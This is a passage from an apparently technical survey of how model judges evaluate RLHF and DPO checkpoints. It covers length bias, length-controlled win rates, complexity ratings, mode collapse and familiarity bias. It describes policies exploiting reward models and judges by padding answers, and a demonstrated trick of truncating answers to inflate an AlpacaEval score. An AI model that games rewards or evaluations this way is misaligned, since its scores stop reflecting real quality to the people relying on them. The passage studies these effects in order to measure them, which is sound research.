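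The panel's preferences did not depend on length alone. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest SFT samples were longer than the length-trained policy's answers but won only about half their comparisons, so training on length must have improved something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to become more descriptive to write more.

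The runs without the penalty fit this explanation. On RLCD, removing the penalty raised the average length from 98 to 163 tokens and lowered the win rate from 64% to 51%. Verbosity bias can't explain why the less-optimised policy did better, because its answers were shorter. The longer answers were most likely worse.

On Stack, by contrast, every method that lengthened the answers won 57% to 59% of its comparisons. The PPO answers averaged about the maximum length allowed, and some of the published samples break off mid-sentence, yet the panel still preferred PPO to SFT. A bias towards length could explain most of that result, although some of the SFT answers were little more than lists of links.

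Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the gain in reward-model score remained when they compared answers of similar length, grouped into 20-token bands. Only 2% remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few SFT answers were as long as the PPO ones. In a WebGPT run with a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and 15% of the gain remained.

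The preference data were only mildly skewed toward longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would match the label 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72, and the correlation was highest on WebGPT, the least skewed dataset. The reward models seem to have learned little from most pairs and relied on a small number of easy ones in which the longer answer won.

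On Stack, balancing the data for length produced a PPO policy that averaged 148 tokens, fewer than SFT. The panel preferred it to standard PPO 57% of the time, even though it was much shorter.

### A stronger KL penalty

Singhal and colleagues also tripled the KL coefficient, from 0.04 to 0.12, and had the panel compare the resulting policy with standard PPO. The less-optimised policy had a win rate of 45% on WebGPT, 45% on Stack and 43% on RLCD.

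Length explains little of this. On RLCD, the policy with the stronger penalty wrote slightly more than standard PPO (97 tokens against 94), and on Stack the lengths were 250 and 257. The difference was large only on WebGPT, where the policy with the stronger penalty averaged 120 tokens and standard PPO averaged 230. But a another policy there, trained with rescaled rewards, averaged 128 tokens and won 49% of its comparisons with standard PPO, so the extra hundred tokens apparently did little to help standard PPO win.

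### Length growth under DPO

DPO also tends to lengthen answers. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. The answers people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected (80 tokens against 76 for dialogue, and 38 against 35 for summaries). Yet DPO without length control produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The growth was smaller on Singhal and colleagues' datasets, ranging from 15% on RLCD to 64% on WebGPT.

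Park and colleagues traced the growth to DPO's implicit reward. This reward had little or no relation to length on the training pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the policy's own outputs. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes part of the growth to the DPO objective itself, which it argues is sensitive to length. It reports that a corrected version of the objective shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

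Park and colleagues' own remedy adds a term to the DPO margin:

α × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer)

A pair then has less influence on training when the preferred answer is the longer one, and more when it is the shorter one.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 compared replies from standard and length-controlled DPO with the preferred replies in the dataset over two passes of training on the dialogue data. Standard DPO nearly doubled the length of its replies within the first tenth of the first pass. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. The length-controlled run improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO, replies about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

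Park and colleagues attribute the early peak to the policy quickly exploiting GPT-4's preference for longer replies. This could explain the fast initial rise, but not why the win rate stopped rising while the replies kept getting longer. If GPT-4 did have this preference, the late checkpoints were probably worse than their win rates indicated.

### Removing the effect of length by regression

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what a policy's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. Their method needs no new verdicts. It begins by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's existing preferences:

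P(policy wins on prompt x) = logistic( model term + length term + instruction term )

Here logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The terms are

- model: θ(policy) − θ(reference), the general difference in ability
- length: φ × tanh(d / s), where d is the policy's length minus the reference's on that prompt, and s is the standard deviation of d
- instruction: (ψ(policy) − ψ(reference)) × γ(x), where γ(x) is the difficulty of the prompt for the reference model

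The tanh function keeps the length feature between −1 and 1, which limits the effect of very large differences in length. The difficulties γ(x) come from a joint fit to all the models on the leaderboard. The other coefficients come from a separate fit for each policy, so adding a new model does not change the existing scores.

The second step sets the length term to zero, calculates the predicted probability for every prompt and averages these probabilities to get the length-controlled win rate.

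The same calculation works for two checkpoints, with the early one as the reference. Suppose the late checkpoint writes 100 words more than the early one on 80% of prompts and 100 words fewer on the other 20%. The judge picks the late checkpoint on 65% of prompts where it is longer and 25% of those where it is shorter. Its raw win rate is

0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 57%

The standard deviation of the length difference is 80 words, so the length feature is tanh(100/80) = 0.85 in the larger group and −0.85 in the smaller. If the prompts are equally difficult, the instruction term drops out and the regression has to satisfy

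θ + 0.85φ = log(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62

θ − 0.85φ = log(0.25 / 0.75) = −1.10

where θ is now the whole model term. The solution is θ = −0.24 and φ = 1.01. With the length term at zero, the late checkpoint's win rate is logistic(−0.24), or 44%. The early checkpoint wins after the correction.

The calculation was possible only because the late checkpoint sometimes wrote the shorter answer. If it had written about 100 words more on every prompt, the effect of length would have been indistinguishable from the difference in ability, and the corrected win rate would have depended heavily on the regression's assumptions. This is a risk when training has lengthened nearly every answer, as it did on WebGPT.

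On AlpacaEval, the length correction made scores much harder to change by asking for longer or shorter answers. When Dubois and colleagues told a version of GPT-4 to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval scores and Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with the correction, although the evidence for a real difference was borderline (p = 0.07).

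The correction also reversed the order of some models on the leaderboard. A Mistral model trained with DPO and using best-of-16 sampling had a raw win rate of 34.9%, against 29.0% for Claude 3 Opus, but its answers were nearly twice as long. After the correction, its win rate fell to 30.0% and Claude's rose to 40.4%. Open models trained on preferences lost the most places.

A developer can still exploit the method. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping in full only those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. The final version penalises large values of φ, which reduced this to 12.2%.

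### Whether length is part of quality

A longer answer may be better because it contains more, in which case removing the effect of length also removes some of the quality. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with those it gave under three different instructions.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Win rate from people | Raw win rate from GPT-4 | Length-controlled win rate |
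|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rates were within about 5 points of those from human judges, while the length-corrected ones were off by 7 to 24 points. People strongly disliked the concise answers, more than GPT-4 did, and the correction hid most of that dislike. Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable because length affects what people prefer.

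Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models at equal length is a simplifying assumption, but defend it by pointing to the closer agreement with Chatbot Arena. They explain that AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because people's preference for longer outputs was similar to the judge's. They added the correction after developers began exploiting the judge's preference in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

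The two findings are compatible. Chatbot Arena compares different models, whose verbosity varies for reasons that have little to do with ability. Hu and colleagues compared one model with itself under different instructions, which changed length and content together. Comparing two checkpoints of one model is closer to the second case, so a large length correction may remove real improvements.

A judge's agreement with people doesn't show how much length should count, because people may overvalue length too. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, applied the same kind of regression to its human votes to adjust for length, headers and lists. In spoken dialogue, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a preference for longer responses of 12.9% among people and 17.3% among model judges, so people shared about three quarters of the models' preference for length.

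Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths instead of adjusting for them afterwards. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, and compared every answer with a reference from its own band. GPT-4's win rates then came within about 1 point of those from human judges. They used this method on TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO lengthened its answers by around 40%.

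| Model size | Gain from DPO, usual reference | Gain from DPO, matched length | Share of the gain remaining, Bradley–Terry scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points | 53% |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points | 56% |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points | 67% |

The last column uses log-odds because the win rates were all below 20% and were higher with matched references. By this measure, length accounted for between a third and a half of DPO's gain, and the rest was a real improvement according to GPT-4's judgments.

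### Length control with current judges

Recent judges still tend to favour longer answers in many settings, consistent with Soumik's padding tests. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) analysed how language models ranked answers to medical questions. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after accounting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position. In longer medical conversations, the difference was up to three places. These are associations, and a longer medical answer may well be more complete. However, in 600 comparisons of reasoning traces, *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) found that the longer trace won less than half the time.

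Telling the judge to ignore length makes little difference. When *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) added this instruction to four judges' prompts, 97% to 99% of their verdicts stayed the same. Either these judges were already ignoring length or the instruction did not stop them from using it. A regression or a matched comparison is a better way to check whether length affects the verdicts.

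Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of a regression in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*. They used reinforcement learning to train one version of Qwen3-4B for quality alone and another with an added length penalty. GPT-4.1 judged the models on Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark that compares answers with a fixed reference.

| Policy | Hard prompts, raw | Hard prompts, length-controlled | Creative writing, raw | Creative writing, length-controlled |
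|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.6 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| Trained for quality | 21.0 | 16.6 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| Trained with a length penalty | 17.1 | 14.1 | 45.5 | 44.5 |

On creative writing, 86% of the gain from training for quality remained after the correction. On hard prompts, only 29% remained, or 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. On those prompts, the starting model also overtook the version with the length penalty, though only by a point.

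That last reversal is surprising because the length penalty had reduced total output on hard prompts from 6,823 tokens to 5,296. But Weng and colleagues count the model's reasoning as well as its answer, so the penalised model may have reasoned less and still written longer answers. A length correction to a win rate should therefore use the length of the text that the judge compares.

### When the less-optimised policy writes more

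A judge's preference for length helps whichever policy writes longer answers. If the checkpoints in the worked example swapped names, the early one would win 57% of the raw comparisons because its answers are usually longer, but the late one would win 56% at equal length. The raw result would look like overoptimisation even though training had improved the answers.

Length can lower a trained policy's win rate when training rewards short answers, either through an explicit length penalty or because of what the reward model has learned. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness whose scores correlated with length at about −0.3. A short refusal is often the safest reply. PPO against this reward did not lengthen the outputs, and a policy that learned to refuse more briefly could lose to its SFT starting point just because its answers were shorter. It might also lose because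 its answers were worse, since Singhal and colleagues noticed that the outputs eventually became strange.

*MDIA* (2026), which describes a set of cooperating medical agents, reports scores from two judges that disagreed about whether a new version of the system was better than the old one. The new version cut the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789. GPT-5.4, grading with a length penalty, scored it 1.1 points higher than the old version, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 1.9 points lower. The shorter answers may have lost content that had earned points from Gemini. The differences are small, and they come from separate grades on 525 samples, not pairwise verdicts.

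If an early checkpoint beats a late one and also writes longer answers, a researcher can repeat the comparison using only prompts where the two answers have similar lengths. If the judge's preference disappears, length or the content that came with it probably explains the result. Human readers can then check whether the late checkpoint's shorter answers left out anything important.

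## What a judge measures when asked which transcript is more complex

A researcher who wants to know whether training has simplified a policy's behaviour may ask a judge which of two transcripts is more complex. The answer is hard to interpret because a transcript can be complex in one sense and simple in another. Judges also seem to respond strongly to elaborate wording. And a single transcript from each policy doesn't show how much either policy's behaviour varies from run to run.

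### What "complex" can mean

| Meaning | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Rare words | Share of words missing from a list of common ones |
| Long sentences | Average number of words per sentence |
| Many ideas | Number of separate points that a reader finds |
| Many distinct actions | Number of different actions in the transcript |
| A deep plan | Longest chain of steps in which each makes the next possible |
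| Unpredictability | Entropy, perplexity or compressed size |

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record each choice. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and compressed size is a text's file size after a program such as gzip has removed repetitions.

Suppose two policies play a text adventure, a game in which the player types commands. The goal is to fetch a lamp from a locked cellar, and the key is in a closed drawer. The first policy goes straight for the lamp:

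*open drawer, take key, unlock cellar, go down, take lamp*

The second wanders about and never finds it:

*open window, read poster, take spoon, ring bell, read poster, drop spoon, sit down, stand up, ring bell, close window*

| | Direct transcript | Wandering transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5 | 10 |
| Distinct actions | 5 | 8 |
| Entropy of the actions | 2.32 bits | 2.92 bits |
| Longest chain of dependent steps | 5 | 2 |
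| Lamp found | Yes | No |

The wandering transcript is more complex by every measure except the depth of the plan. A judge could reasonably pick either transcript, and many judges would also favour the wandering one because it is longer. If it came from an early checkpoint, a judge may be right to call its behaviour more complex, but that is no evidence that the early checkpoint plays better.

Some researchers who collect complexity ratings ask raters to score wordiness separately. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer* (2023), a set of rated answers from the chip company Nvidia, raters placed each answer on a spectrum from simple to complex and rated its verbosity separately.

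### Why quality needs its own question

People's ratings of complexity and helpfulness are only weakly correlated on ordinary chatbot answers. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each of about 21,000 answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Complexity had a correlation of 0.18 with helpfulness, so it accounts for about 3% of the variation in helpfulness ratings.

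The raters also agreed less about complexity than about helpfulness. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.43 for complexity and 0.79 for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues had widened this gap by dropping answers whose raters disagreed strongly about helpfulness, but the figures before that step were 0.42 and 0.71. A model judge that disagrees with one person about complexity may therefore be no worse than a second person.

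In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found a much closer relationship between complexity and quality. They told five language models to use short words, as if writing to a child, or technical terms, as if they were experts. Other instructions made the models sound hesitant or authoritative. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the 1,500 outputs, another marked errors, and a third rated complexity and assertiveness. Quality correlated with complexity at 0.53 and with assertiveness at 0.68.

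The style instructions probably explain part of the difference from HelpSteer2. They produced everything from nursery language to jargon, while the HelpSteer2 answers were mostly at the simpler end of the scale, and a wider range usually gives a higher correlation. People also tended to rate simply written outputs as less assertive, so some of the 0.53 may reflect a liking for confidence.

Hosking and colleagues expected complex language to make readers overlook factual errors by making the writer seem knowledgeable. To check, they marked the errors in 300 outputs themselves. Crowdworkers did miss more errors when the output was assertive, but their estimates of factual errors did not change significantly with complexity. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex outputs, so if anything the crowdworkers underrated the accuracy of those outputs. Complexity did mislead them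 about repetition, which they noticed less often in complex outputs.

Even when people rate each quality separately, one rating can affect another. In another part of the study, crowdworkers rated some outputs that had been written for a different prompt. These outputs were irrelevant but no less factually accurate, yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them, apparently because a bad first impression affected their other ratings. Hosking and colleagues therefore had good reason to collect quality and complexity ratings from different people. The equivalent precaution with a model judge is to ask the two questions in separate prompts, so that the first verdict can't influence the second.

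These results come from human raters, and a model judge could behave differently. But they show that the relationship between complexity and quality depends heavily on the outputs being compared, so a complexity verdict can't replace a quality verdict.

### GPT-3.5's complexity scores

*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2023) used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to score the complexity of instructions and, separately, the quality of responses. The goal was to pick the best examples for supervised fine-tuning.

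When first asked to score each instruction by itself from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 gave high scores to almost everything. It gave 8 to a request for a birthday wish for someone who loves animals, and 8, 7 and 8 to three increasingly elaborate versions of the same request.

Liu and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 write five successively more complex versions of each instruction by adding constraints, details or reasoning steps. They showed GPT-3.5 the original and the five new versions in one prompt and asked it to rank and score them. It now gave the four birthday requests scores of 1, 2, 4 and 6.

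The scores are better spread out, but they partly measure vocabulary. The request that scored 2 mentions dogs, cats, birds and reptiles, while the one that scored 4 asks for much the same thing but uses the words "canines", "felines", "avians" and "cold-blooded creatures". If the six versions appeared in the order GPT-3.5 wrote them, GPT-3.5 could also have given rising scores because of their position, so anyone repeating the test should shuffle them.

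GPT-3.5's quality scores show the same weakness. One instruction asked for the title of a book about a political movement in the 1940s. The first answer was a single sentence with a title. Later answers added general praise, such as how valuable the book was, and left out part of the title. When GPT-3.5 scored four of the answers one at a time for accuracy, it gave each 4.5 out of 5. When it ranked them together for quality, it gave them 2, 3, 4 and 5, with longer answers scoring higher. Liu and colleagues asked about complexity and quality separately, but in these examples GPT-3.5 gave higher scores to more elaborate wording on both.

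"What Makes Good Data for Alignment?" tested GPT-3.5's side-by-side complexity scores by choosing the 6,000 examples scored as most complex from a large pool, fine-tuning LLaMA 13B on them, and having GPT-4 grade the fine-tuned model on MT-Bench. It ran this test on a pool of good training data and on a weaker pool. GPT-3.5 was too expensive to run on every example, so a small model was trained to imitate its scores.

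| Selection method | Good pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest instructions | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Highest perplexity of the response | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| GPT-3.5's individual scores, 50,000 examples | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| Imitated side-by-side scores, 50,000 examples | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Imitated side-by-side scores, whole pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |

Selecting examples by GPT-3.5's individual scores gave worse results than selecting them at random. Selecting by side-by-side scores worked better, which favours pairwise judging. But in the good pool, it clearly beat random selection only when all 300,000 examples were available to choose from. The test is also indirect, because it measures how useful the chosen examples were for training, and GPT-3.5 could have measured complexity well without finding useful examples.

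As a measure of quality, response length did nearly as well as the imitated scores based on GPT-3.5. In the weaker pool, choosing the longest responses gave an MT-Bench score of 5.65, against 5.67 for the imitated scores. In the good pool the gap was wider, at 5.94 against 6.19.

### When a count beats a judge

Researchers have compared counts with model judges most thoroughly in work on readability. Readability formulas, which date back to the 1940s, combine simple counts such as words per sentence and syllables per word. In *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, Thieffry and Martinc (2026) tested five open models against such formulas on texts whose reading levels had been assigned by people. The table gives the rank correlation with those levels for the best formula and for the model set-up that had done best on smaller samples. That set-up was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasoned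 before answering and saw one example per level.

| Texts | Best formula | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Newsela (English, school grades) | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| OneStopEnglish (for learners of English) | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| WeeBit (English, ages 7 to 16) | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Slovenian school textbooks | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Average sentence length was the best formula for all three English collections. Newsela is an easy case for it because editors made several versions of each article, partly by shortening the sentences, so counting words per sentence comes close to measuring what they changed. Larger models might do better than this one, but they would have little room to improve on 0.95.

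Formulas can do much worse when difficulty depends on what the reader already knows. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) used 60 summaries of scientific papers that people had rated for ease of reading. The most widely used formula, Flesch–Kincaid, correlated at 0.16 with the human ratings, and the best of eight formulas reached 0.37. Five language models scored between 0.45 and 0.56. One summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained that it was a very serious lung disease. People gave this summary an average of 4.05 out of 5 for ease of reading, while most of the formulas put it at college level or above.

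A model's ratings depend heavily on the prompt. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (Grossman and Chen, 2026) tested ten open models on 14 datasets. With an earlier prompting method that asked for a number on an arbitrary scale, the models beat the best readability formula on only 6 of the 14. Grossman and Chen added the human raters' scale definitions to the prompt where the raters had used a defined scale. They also averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so a model that gives 60% to a score of 3 and 40% to a score of 4 produces a rating of 3.4. This combination beat the earlier methods on 13 of the 14 datasets, and it offers a way to avoid the bunched scores that Liu and colleagues saw.

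When Thieffry and Martinc removed the description of each level from the prompt, agreement with the human levels fell for all four models they tested this way. For the Qwen model, the average correlation dropped from 0.60 to 0.47. A judge asked only which transcript is "more complex" similarly has no definition to work from.

Combining a judge with a count works better still. Grossman and Chen put both scores on a common scale and calculated

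c × (model's score) + (1 − c) × (formula's score)

where c is the model's own stated confidence, between 0.1 and 0.9. The combination beat the formulas on all 14 datasets and the models alone on 11.

A script can count the steps, distinct actions and repetitions in a transcript of actions more reliably than a judge, and with less compute. A judge is more useful for counting ideas, since that requires understanding the text. To measure plan depth, researchers who still have the game can delete one step at a time from a successful run and replay it to see which steps were necessary. Without the game, they have to rely on a judge or a human reader.

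Compressed size is a good measure of repetition if the transcripts are about the same length and long enough that the file's fixed overhead doesn't matter. But random behaviour scores as the most complex, because random sequences have no patterns for compression to exploit. A policy that typed commands at random would score much higher than one that carried out a careful plan.

### Surprise and elaboration in short stories

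People and model judges seem to differ most when "complex" means unpredictable. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models. People and a model judge rated each story from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written it.

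On the human-written stories, the judge's ratings agreed most with people's on elaboration, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and only 0.01 for surprise. People's creativity ratings were closely related to their ratings for novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's creativity ratings were most closely related to its ratings for elaboration and unrelated to its ratings for surprise.

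The judge also gave all 100 machine-written stories a perfect 5 for creativity, and human stories an average of 4.90. People rated the two groups 3.27 and 3.16, which was not a significant difference. Bunched scores were therefore still a problem in 2026, and a pairwise comparison might have been more informative.

Automatic measures could not replace human ratings here, because most of their correlations with those ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2. The highest was 0.29, between elaboration and a compression ratio that measures how repetitive a story's sentence structure is. People tended to rate stories with more repetitive structure as slightly more elaborate, so a compression measure can rate a story as less complex when readers find it more complex. The judge's ratings for all 11 qualities, including surprise, were lower for stories that were less predictable to the same model. This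 could be a sign of familiarity bias, a preference for text to which the judge assigns high probability.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. A model judge's novelty scores helped predict which of two pieces of creative writing experts would prefer, and each additional point of difference in novelty multiplied the odds of a preference by 1.88. But the judge's scores fitted the experts' choices only slightly better than the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's wording already exists elsewhere. The experts were also choosing the piece they preferred, and they may like novel writing without thinking it complex.

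All this evidence comes from instructions, articles, summaries and stories. No published experiment seems to have had a model compare the complexity of action transcripts from a more optimised and a less optimised policy, then checked its verdicts against human judgements or counts. Based on the studies of written text, narration and wording would probably sway the model, but how well it would recognise a deep plan is unknown.

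### Why less optimisation can leave more variety

The complexity of one transcript is different from the variety of a policy's behaviour across games. A policy that repeats the same ten wandering steps in every game has no variety, even though each transcript is fairly complex. Transcripts can also be simple when behaviour varies a lot, as when a policy takes a different direct route each time.

Training tends to reduce variety because it keeps favouring whichever option earns more, even if the difference is small. Suppose a policy chooses between two outputs, "pizza" with a reward of 10 and "cookies" with a reward of 11, and starts by choosing each half the time. PPO adjusts each choice according to its advantage, which is the reward minus the reward that the policy expects on average. If p is the current probability of cookies, the expected reward is 10 + p, and the advantage of cookies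 is

11 − (10 + p) = 1 − p

This stays positive until p reaches 1, so without a penalty, training keeps raising the probability of cookies until the policy almost never chooses pizza.

A gentler update rule, called action-conditioned TD error or ACTDE, compares the reward with what the policy expects *from that particular choice*. Once the policy has learned that cookies earn 11, choosing cookies again brings no surprise and no further update. In a simple case like this one, each option's reward is in effect added once to its score on a log scale, and the final probability of cookies is

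e¹¹ / (e¹⁰ + e¹¹) = 73%

| | PPO | ACTDE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cookies | 100% | 73% |
| Entropy | 0 bits | 0.84 bits |
| Average reward | 11 | 10.73 |

A judge given one output from each policy can't detect the difference in variety. In 73% of comparisons, both outputs are "cookies". In the other 27%, the ACTDE policy's output is "pizza" and the PPO policy's is "cookies". If the judge prefers the output with the higher reward and ties count as half a win, PPO's win rate is 63%. That correctly reflects PPO's higher average reward. But the verdicts would be the same if the ACTDE policy always chose pizza on a fixed 27% of prompts and cookies on the rest. Asking which output is more complex would not help, because each output is a single word.

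Several samples for the same prompt reveal the difference between the two policies. Ten outputs from the ACTDE policy will include at least one "pizza" about 96% of the time, while ten from the PPO policy will all be the same.

The evidence that ACTDE works outside such simple cases is weak. Its developers trained a very small transformer to play the prisoner's dilemma, a game of cooperation and betrayal, against its own previous move. PPO quickly settled on alternating between the two moves. ACTDE kept a mixture, but the mixture differed between runs, changed very slowly and may have been drifting towards choosing at random, which would be a failure to learn. The developers also planned to compare the two methods on language models playing text adventures, which would have produced transcripts for a judge to compare. The models never learned to play, so this comparison never happened.

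The developers blamed PPO's collapse on the estimate of expected reward, which in their example jumped up and down after every choice and so allowed the same reward to reinforce cookies again and again. Critics replied that a learning rate that shrinks over time would remove the jumps, and that the real problem is insufficient exploration, since a policy that stops trying alternatives can't discover that they are better. Reinforcement learning has many standard remedies for this, such as an entropy bonus. The critics are right that the jumps aren't needed for PPO to collapse in the pizza example, since the calculation above uses the exact expected reward and PPO still ends up choosing only cookies.

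They also questioned whether variety is desirable once the policy has learned which action is best. Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for an action that could injure a co-worker. Starting from equal probabilities, ACTDE would leave it choosing the dangerous action about once in 24,000 choices, when the right probability is zero. One of the developers answered that a reward is a tool for shaping how a model makes decisions and need not identify the best action, so a limited amount of reinforcement may be enough.

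The KL penalty also limits how far a policy can collapse, but at the usual settings it doesn't limit it much. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty gives each output a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

With β = 1, this gives the same 27/73 mixture as ACTDE. With β = 0.05, the odds in favour of cookies are e²⁰ to 1, or about 485 million to 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that with a weak penalty, the ideal policy under the usual objective puts most of its probability on a single group of high-reward outputs, so a better algorithm would not preserve variety.

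The same can happen when several outputs earn equal rewards. If the starting model gives one correct answer 100 times the probability of another, the formula keeps that ratio however long training lasts. GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards so that all high-reward outputs receive substantial probability, and report that this improved variety and performance.

### Whether RLHF reduces variety in practice

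The best controlled evidence comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, and drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both policies at temperature 1. They measured the variety within each set of 16 in three ways:

- the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length
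- one minus the average similarity between the summaries' embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning
- how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another

The PPO policy's summaries varied much less than the SFT policy's in wording and emphasis (the first two measures), but were about as logically consistent with one another (the third). Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts. PPO again had less variety, though the gap was smaller, which suggests that it had adopted a somewhat uniform style. Best-of-16 sampling also used a reward model but had no such loss on the first two measures, so the reward model alone can't explain the uniformity.

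GPT-4 judged summaries from the SFT and PPO policies against a human reference and preferred the PPO policy's, even though they were less varied.

A less-optimised policy does not always have more variety. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, which should have kept the policy closer to the SFT model, variety within each set of summaries fell further. This goes against the simple formula above, and they have no explanation for it. They also saw no meaningful differences in early tests on general instructions, but their measures were designed for short texts and may not work well on longer answers.

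*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a LessWrong post, reached a more sceptical conclusion. An earlier post had noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave "97" surprisingly often when asked for a random number. OpenAI had trained that model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated outputs, though many readers blamed RLHF. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF and did not collapse onto 97. On a handful of similar prompts, neither the fine-tuned models nor their base model consistently had the lowest entropy.

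According to a caveat added later to the post, GPT-4 had lower entropy on some tasks after RLHF than before it, and overoptimised policies also have lower entropy. The post's position was still that there was no strong reason to expect RLHF to cause more collapse than other fine-tuning.

A reader objected that next-token entropy can miss sameness across whole outputs. For example, a model that opens its stories in 16 equally likely ways but always ends them with a wedding has 4 bits of entropy in its openings and none in its endings. The reader had noticed such sameness in text-davinci-003's poems, which were almost all cheerful and sentimental, and suggested comparing the embeddings of complete outputs. The post's author had already tried that but found large distances even between similar texts.

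The two findings can be reconciled. Kirk and colleagues compared whole summaries from PPO and SFT versions of the same starting model, while the LessWrong post compared single tokens from models whose training OpenAI had only partly described. Kirk and colleagues' result is much stronger evidence that PPO can reduce variety, at least in summaries. The LessWrong post shows that supervised fine-tuning can also reduce it, especially when the training data are outputs that people have selected, so an SFT policy's outputs aren't necessarily varied.

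To compare the variety of two checkpoints' outputs, a researcher can follow Kirk and colleagues and draw a set of outputs from each checkpoint for every prompt, at the same temperature. The compressed size of each set is one measure of variety, since 16 nearly identical transcripts joined into one file compress to little more than the size of one. The researcher can also show a judge both sets and ask which is more varied, after testing the judge on sets with known differences. Quality needs to be measured separately, because a policy that types random commands would score high on variety.

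## Whether judges favour text that is familiar to them

Language models tend to prefer text they can easily predict, whether or not they wrote it. In a controlled 2026 comparison, judges gave models from their own family about 7 percentage points more support than other judges did, and much of that advantage correlated with how predictable the text was. A bias of this size could decide a close contest between two checkpoints, but it doesn't always favour the less-optimised one. No published study seems to have measured it on two checkpoints of the same model.

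### Perplexity

The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. A language model reads a text as a series of T tokens and gives each one a probability based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The perplexity of the text is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) × sum over all tokens of log p(token | everything before it) )

Lower perplexity means that a text is more familiar to the judge. If a judge gives the tokens of a three-token reply probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is the inverse, 4, the same as if four tokens had been equally likely at each step.

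A model's own outputs usually have low perplexity under that model, because it mostly picks tokens to which it assigns high probability. Self-preference could therefore be a special case of familiarity bias. Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference on MT-Bench but had too little data to determine whether it existed.

### Whether judges recognise their own writing

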